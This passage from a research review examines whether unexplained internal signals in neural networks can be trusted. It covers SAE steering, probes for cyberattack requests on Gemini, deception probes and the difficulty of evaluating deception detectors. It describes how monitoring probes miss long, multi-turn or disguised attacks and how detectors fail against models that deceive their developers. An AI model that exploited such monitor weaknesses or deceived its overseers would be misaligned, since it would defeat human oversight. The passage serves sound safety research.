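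Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, measured the gap between a feature's activity and its effect more systematically, in a network that plans a car's path from a camera image. They edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded how each feature's activity changed. Then they amplified the features that had responded most and measured the braking in the planned path. We might expect a feature that becomes more active when the light turns red to increase braking when amplified.

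The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and the correlation between the two changes was 0.17. Gagvani and colleagues present this as evidence that the features do what they appear to do. This is true on average, but the relationship is weak, so an engineer who chose a feature because it responds to red lights would have a good chance of picking one that makes the car brake less.

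### Predicting which features respond

Researchers can partly predict how strongly they will need to steer with a feature without knowing what it means. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and found the smallest strength at which each one raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They compared this strength with the geometry of the SAE, particularly how closely each feature's direction aligns with those of its 50 nearest neighbours among the SAE's features. Researchers can calculate this alignment from the SAE's weights before running the language model.

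In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with closer neighbours needed less steering strength, with a rank correlation of −0.546 among the 73 features that reached the threshold. This is probably because steering with one feature also pushes the model a little along each of its close neighbours. For example, if two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles), adding two units of one raises the reading along the other by one unit. In support of this explanation, Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features were more than three times as aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of the other features.

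The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the correlations were between −0.16 and −0.27. In Qwen3-8B, geometry couldn't rank the features that responded, and the features that never reached the threshold tended to have closer neighbours, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Khan and colleagues tested only refusals. Even in Gemma, geometry predicted the order of the features much better than the strength each one needed.

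If the explanation is right, the features easiest to steer with are also the least specific. An engineer who picks one because it responds quickly may be changing dozens of related features too. Khan and colleagues raise this possibility but leave measuring the side effects to later work.

### Directions named after their effects

An engineer can also look for directions that change a model's behaviour and name their effects afterwards. The forum post *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* fine-tuned copies of Qwen1.5-14B to give responses unlike the original model's, without specifying how they should differ. An extra term in the training objective kept the copies from producing gibberish. The average difference between a copy's activations and the original's gave a direction, and a language model described how steering with it changed the responses.

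In 20 attempts, five directions reproduced the new behaviour well, and three of these had a clear effect. One made the model ask follow-up questions, one made it preachy, and one made it more empathetic. Another was described as "adds a third character to the conversation", but when the author subtracted it instead of adding it, the model wrote alliterative, poetic text. One of the 20 copies became rude to almost everyone, but its direction didn't make the original model rude.

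Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, found directions without any training. They had a model respond to the same prompt 30 times, averaged the activations over each response, and calculated the two directions along which these averages varied most. They steered the model both ways along each direction and asked a language model for one word to describe the difference between the resulting texts, such as "formality". This labels each direction by its effect on the text, without examining what activates it.

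Eight people separately listed the style controls they would like for each prompt. With Qwen3.5-4B, 73% of the directions matched something on their lists, although the test for a match was fairly lenient. When people compared the steered texts with the labels, 76% of their accuracy ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The method did much worse on DeepSeek's 7B chat model, where only 35% of the directions matched. That model's main directions seemed to concern the format of the response more than its style. In preliminary tests, directions built from labelled examples steered more strongly than the ones Mallavarapu and Gu discovered.

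These results show that an engineer can turn an unreadable direction into a usable control. They don't show that effects nobody can describe are useful, because both methods needed a language model to describe the effect and counted the direction as a failure when the model found no clear description. The main differences between several responses to one prompt were differences of style that people recognise, which is not very surprising, since the model that wrote them learned from human text.

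Someone might still want an effect they can't describe if it improved something they can measure, as when the invented word made Gemma's responses more probable according to a stronger model. But they would then have to understand the measure instead, because they would be relying on it to represent what they want.

### What trials can miss

A person who wants to steer a model on purpose has to know what a direction does to the output. They can learn this by testing the direction, without knowing what it represents or what activates it. But the tests have to cover the strengths they plan to use. When Ronge and colleagues amplified a tennis feature slightly and asked for the model's favourite sport, its answer changed from baseball to soccer. It started talking about tennis only at twice that strength.

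Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a stranger case in Qwen3-1.7B. One feature was labelled as concerning the model's disclaimers about being an AI, which appeared in 87.5% of its unsteered responses to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature, which should have produced more disclaimers, instead made the model write like a contemplative philosopher, though often not very coherently. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with coherent text in which the model spoke as "we".

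Side effects are harder to find by trial than the main effect, because the person steering the model doesn't know where to look. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in the Qwen model, concerned with philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. With any one of them suppressed, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three at the same setting, the recipe and the tyre instructions kept their grammatical form but had placeholder words in place of the content.

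The combined push was nearly twice as large as a single one, but its size alone does not seem to explain the damage. Pushes along random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced this kind of text in only 6 of 2,400 responses, compared with 7 of 72 for the three features together. Testing each feature alone would not have revealed the problem, and nobody can test every combination, because an SAE with 32,000 features has more than five trillion sets of three.

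The usual automatic checks, which detect looping text and abnormal length, may also miss the damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which these checks flagged no degraded responses, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. Someone who relied on such checks could conclude that a direction had no side effects when it had made the model's writing much poorer.

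Sampling can easily miss rare side effects, even with a good check. More trials help only if they include the kind of request that triggers the side effect.

Knowing what a feature responds to can help people choose those trials. Someone who had only tried a feature on sentences about coffee would have no reason to test it on a sentence about a funeral, but might think of doing so if they knew that it detects the letters "coff", which also begin "coffin".

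## Whether an unexplained signal can be trusted in new conditions

Any signal that people learn from examples can fail in new conditions, because the examples rarely separate the thing people care about from everything that happens to go with it. A feature that detects the letters "coff", for example, works well as a coffee detector until a text mentions a coffin. Joshi and colleagues mention texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. If every favourable review in a collection is about a restaurant and every unfavourable one is about a hotel, a direction that separates the two groups perfectly may represent either praise or restaurants. Telling which requires a review that breaks the pattern, such as a favourable review of a hotel.

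Researchers call this kind of change distribution shift, meaning that people use a tool on inputs that differ from those it was fitted on. People who insist on readable measurements say they can predict when a signal will fail if they know what it means. Others, who judge signals by their reliability, answer that people can test for failure instead.

### Predicting what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs

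Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The right answer was yes for half of the training strings, which were properly nested, like (()), and no for the rest, which had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can get all of these right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each kind. The two rules disagree only on strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, and the training data contained none of these.

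All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they treated unfamiliar ones very differently. Some counted brackets, some came close to checking the nesting, and another 18 used only the first bracket. These 18 can't have used that rule on familiar strings, where it is right only about three-quarters of the time, so their answers on those strings didn't reveal it.

Li and colleagues examined a network's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow. These heads set how much weight each earlier position gets when the network computes its answer. Some heads singled out the positions where the string so far had more closing brackets than opening ones. A properly nested string has no such positions, so a network that tracks them is probably checking the nesting. The researchers used only familiar strings to look for these heads.

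Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to apply the nesting rule to most of the unfamiliar strings. Of the networks that followed the rule, 68% had such a head. The 96% slightly overstates how well the heads predict the rule, because under some training settings every network learned nesting anyway. On random groups of held-out networks, the heads predicted the rule with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the training settings alone. But when the held-out networks all had a combination of depth and training settings that the predictor had never seen, the AUC for the settings alone fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the AUC for the heads was 0.73.

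Li and colleagues tested the natural explanation, that these heads carry out the nesting check, by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly, which erases the pattern. Networks whose heads had attended to the offending positions in the unfamiliar strings then followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected. Networks whose heads had attended to all the other positions followed it more closely than before. Both kinds of head were about equally good signs that a network would check the nesting, but the second kind was interfering with the check.

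The experiment also casts doubt on conclusions that researchers draw from removing parts of a network. Erasing the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads of the most common type reversed their usual pattern on unfamiliar strings, so even a careful account of what a head does under familiar conditions could easily have been wrong about what it does elsewhere.

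This result gives some support to using a signal whatever it means, since the heads did not need to cause behaviour to predict it in new conditions. Li and colleagues also trained a predictor on 15 summary numbers defined without reference to nesting, such as the largest attention weight. It did about as well as the readable rule, with an AUC of 0.88 on random held-out networks and 0.75 on unseen settings.

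But that predictor had to learn from 150 networks whose behaviour on the unfamiliar strings was already known, and such examples might not have been available. The readable rule came from thinking about what nesting requires, so someone with a single network and no unfamiliar strings could have made the same guess. The guess was usually right about the behaviour, even where the obvious account of the mechanism was wrong.

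These results come from tiny networks with two candidate rules that the researchers had chosen. Nobody has a list of the rules that a commercial chatbot might follow in new conditions. In a second test, on 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, a similar kind of head predicted which rule a network followed with an AUC of 0.76, but removing the heads made almost no difference.

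### Probes for Gemini and for deception

Developers of commercial models mostly test their probes by changing the inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the findings to deploy such probes on Gemini. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on long ones takes a lot of computing power. But users can give Gemini up to about a million tokens (words or word fragments) at once, such as whole collections of code.

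The table compares some of the probes with language models that received written instructions to look for attacks.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
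| Attention probe that uses the highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe that adds up the highest token scores from 20 detectors | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with written instructions | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose that each token of an attack scores 2, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe raises the alarm if the average is above 0. An attack of 1,000 tokens with 500 harmless ones around it averages 1, so the probe detects it. With 899,000 harmless tokens around it, the average falls to about −0.997 and the probe misses the attack, even though the attack's own tokens still score 2.

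Training on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues got most of the benefit with fewer resources by scoring ten tokens at a time and using the highest score. Using the highest score can cause false alarms, because a very long prompt is more likely to contain something harmless that scores highly. The probe that relied on single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

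The researchers could diagnose and repair this failure without finding out what the probe's direction stands for. They needed to know how the probe combined its readings, which is clear from its formula. They also needed to know which change in conditions to expect and to produce new prompts with known right answers, neither of which is always possible.

The researchers were less successful with other changes. The probe they selected, which used ten-token windows, missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions missed 14% and 21%. Combining the two produced fewer errors overall than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. In the combination, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash.

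Probes for deception have generalized less well to new data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.948 and 1.000 for five probes on data like their training data. On one new dataset, four of the five scored above 0.95. On another, in which models play characters who may have a reason to lie, the highest AUC was 0.706.

The paper suggests a reason for the difference. In the training data and the easier new dataset, the honest and deceptive answers had exactly the same wording, and only the instructions before them differed. In the harder dataset, the deception was in what the answer said. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise a situation that calls for deception. Such probes would be little help with a model that deceives its developers without being instructed to.

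An earlier probe on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had scored 0.964 on the harder dataset, so larger models may represent deception in a way that generalizes better. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) instead changes the probe, restricting it to some of the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most. The aim is to exclude directions that are useful only on the training data.

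### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Some signals pass every ordinary test and then fail when someone makes a change too small to notice. The MIT experiment with relabelled photographs is the best-known evidence for this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) distinguish two properties of a feature, which in their case is any number calculated from a picture. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the feature's reading for picture x. The feature is useful if

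average of y × f(x) > 0.

It is robust if the average stays above zero even after someone alters each picture in the most damaging way possible within a small limit.

Suppose a feature has a value of 0.1 for every cat and −0.1 for every dog in ordinary photographs, so it separates the two perfectly. If an invisible change to a photograph can shift the value by 0.3, it can turn a cat's 0.1 into −0.2, which indicates a dog. A feature with values of 2 and −2 would still separate cats from dogs after a shift of that size.

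Ilyas and colleagues ran the relabelling experiment to test whether networks learn useful features that aren't robust. When they chose the mistaken labels at random, a network trained on the altered pictures got 63.3% of ordinary test pictures right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Guessing would get 10% right, and normal training gets 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, training on the altered pictures gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

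A follow-up analysis found that a little visible information had leaked into the random labels. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which the wrong labels followed a fixed rule. For example, every picture of a dog was altered towards "cat" and labelled "cat". A network that learned from what people can see would then call ordinary dogs cats. The new networks still classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, so the invisible patterns often outweighed the visible ones.

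Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They also filtered the patterns out of the training pictures, and networks trained on the filtered pictures resisted small alterations much better. However, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that those networks were less accurate on ordinary pictures.

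Later work has qualified this finding but not overturned it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates altered pictures that exploit real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network and carry no information about the world. The invisible patterns may also be less foreign to people than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an altered picture. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the pictures tested.

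So a signal can be unreadable, useful and fragile at once. In this case, being unreadable and being fragile are connected, because people can't be seeing a pattern that invisible changes can reverse. The connection doesn't hold for every unreadable quantity. One that nobody can follow because it has a billion terms might be very stable.

Such patterns are reasonable to use for sorting holiday pictures, but not for checking pictures from people who want to fool the checker. Similarly, a signal measured inside a language model can stop being useful when developers train models against it.

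### When nobody knows the right answers

Li and colleagues could see which rule each network followed, and Kramár and colleagues knew which prompts were attacks. But there are hardly any confirmed cases of a model deceiving its developers on which to test a signal for deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider this the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception.

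Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player who bluffs to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog, so a detector that works on it might miss a model that deceives strategically.

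Researchers often get models to lie by putting them in a fictional scenario, and then it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a part. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop role-playing in the scenarios of one popular honesty benchmark, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. When a more plausible prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. This suggests that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, so it may have been mistaken rather than lying when it claimed to be Qwen.

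Several ways around the problem help only partly:

- Researchers can use the model's written reasoning as evidence, since a model that writes down its plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But this counts all unwritten deception as honesty, and a detector trained on these labels may learn only to recognise written plans.
- They can train a false belief into a model so that they know what it believes. They then have to check that the training worked, which again means finding out what the model believes.
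- They can collect suspicious behaviour from real use, but it usually has many possible explanations besides deception.

Another option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could currently show that it had worked, and that a developer would want evidence before halting a model's release because of a detector. Dropping another safeguard because of a detector that doesn't work may be a worse mistake than halting a release unnecessarily.

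When researchers don't have the correct answers, they often use another model's judgement instead. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled responses as honest, ambiguous or deceptive. A probe that agrees with those labels may still be wrong, because GPT-4o may have mislabelled the responses.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that the difficulty goes beyond a shortage of data. Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather and whose developers mark its answers using a set of instruments. One possible AI reports the actual weather, and another reports what the developers will believe after reading the instruments. While the instruments work, the two give the same answers and get the same marks. If the wind gauge jams, their answers differ, and developers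 who don't know about the fault would mark the honest answer wrong.

According to the theorem, no training strategy based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still succeed, and the theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the network. But a probe trained on questions that people can check faces a similar ambiguity, because it may find a direction for what is true or one for what people would accept as true. The two can differ on questions that people cannot check, where the probe is most needed.

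### Searching for knowledge without labels

If people can't supply the right answers, they might instead look for a direction that behaves as knowledge should. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method of this kind called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to make one text and "No" to make another, and records the model's activation for each. A probe turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Since exactly one of the texts is true, the probabilities should add up to 1. The method adjusts the probe to reduce

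(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

across many questions. The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second penalises a probe that avoids committing itself. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method never needs to know whether cats are mammals.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the penalty can't distinguish knowledge from any other yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and swap the two values when it doesn't. Both terms of the penalty would then be zero for every question, so this probe would score as well as a perfect probe for the truth. The proof doesn't show that a search would find such a probe. The probe it finds depends on which properties are prominent in the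 activations.

In experiments, unsupervised methods did learn prominent properties instead of the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Two of the methods had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", and contrast-consistent search did so perfectly in many of its runs. When the prompts mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the review, the methods learned to predict Alice's opinion. The activations still contained information about whether the review itself was positive or negative, but less prominently.

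In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods with distractions more realistic than the added word "Banana". On solutions to maths problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. On a set of public statements, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked for correctness.

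They also tried the methods on a task closer to monitoring, telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, as they would be in real use, the only method with an AUC above 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Training a probe on easy questions with known answers can therefore help with harder ones, but not reliably.

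A search also can't find a concept that the model has no reason to connect with the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. When the prompt asked only which of two poems was better, the method did no better than guessing. The example was designed to be impossible, but someone looking for a new kind of misbehaviour may unknowingly be in a similar position.

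Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures can go unnoticed. Researchers noticed them only because they had the right answers for their test data. People would use such a search where they have no answers, and it would then return a consistent and confident direction with no sign that it tracks political leaning.

### Whether testing matters more than meaning

The failed searches can count as evidence both against trusting unexplained signals and against trusting readable names. They found unexplained directions that had been given a readable name, "knowledge", which was wrong. Someone who treated such a direction as a number of unknown meaning would at least have had no reason to trust it without testing it.

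Readable detectors fail in new conditions too. Kramár and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite instructions that were easy to read, but the share of attacks it missed rose from 11% to 55% when the prompts became long. In an earlier comparison by Google DeepMind, a probe on SAE features did worse than a plain probe on new kinds of harmful request. Verbalisers produce readable claims that are often false. Li and colleagues cite further studies in which SAE features or steering directions that worked on one set of data failed on another. These failures give some support to the view that only testing matters, and that people should trust a signal as far as they have tested it.

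Testing a signal in new conditions seems more informative than explaining it, wherever people can get the correct answers for those conditions. The engineers at Google DeepMind learned more from a set of long attacks with known labels than they would have from a description of what the probe's direction represents. A readable description can't replace such tests, because it is itself a claim that needs testing.

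But people can test a signal only under changes they have thought of, and a hypothesis about what the signal means helps them think of more, as it did with the coffee feature. For example, a researcher who suspects that a deception probe responds to instructions to lie can check whether it misses lies that nobody asked for. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that researchers need to know what causes a result before they can say where else it will hold. ARC hopes to make human interpretation unnecessary by calculating what a network will do under any stated distribution of inputs, but nobody can yet do this for trained networks of a useful size.

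When there are no known answers to check a signal against, people can test it only indirectly, and the test depends much more on what the signal means. The dog's owner can't ask it whether it is pretending, but can look sceptical and see whether it stops whining. To the extent that this test works, it does so because pretending involves a view of what the owner believes. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments on language models, in which researchers change what a model has reason to believe and check whether its behaviour changes as a deceiver's would. A researcher could also check whether a probe's reading changes along with the behaviour, but would first have to decide that the reading is supposed to represent deception.
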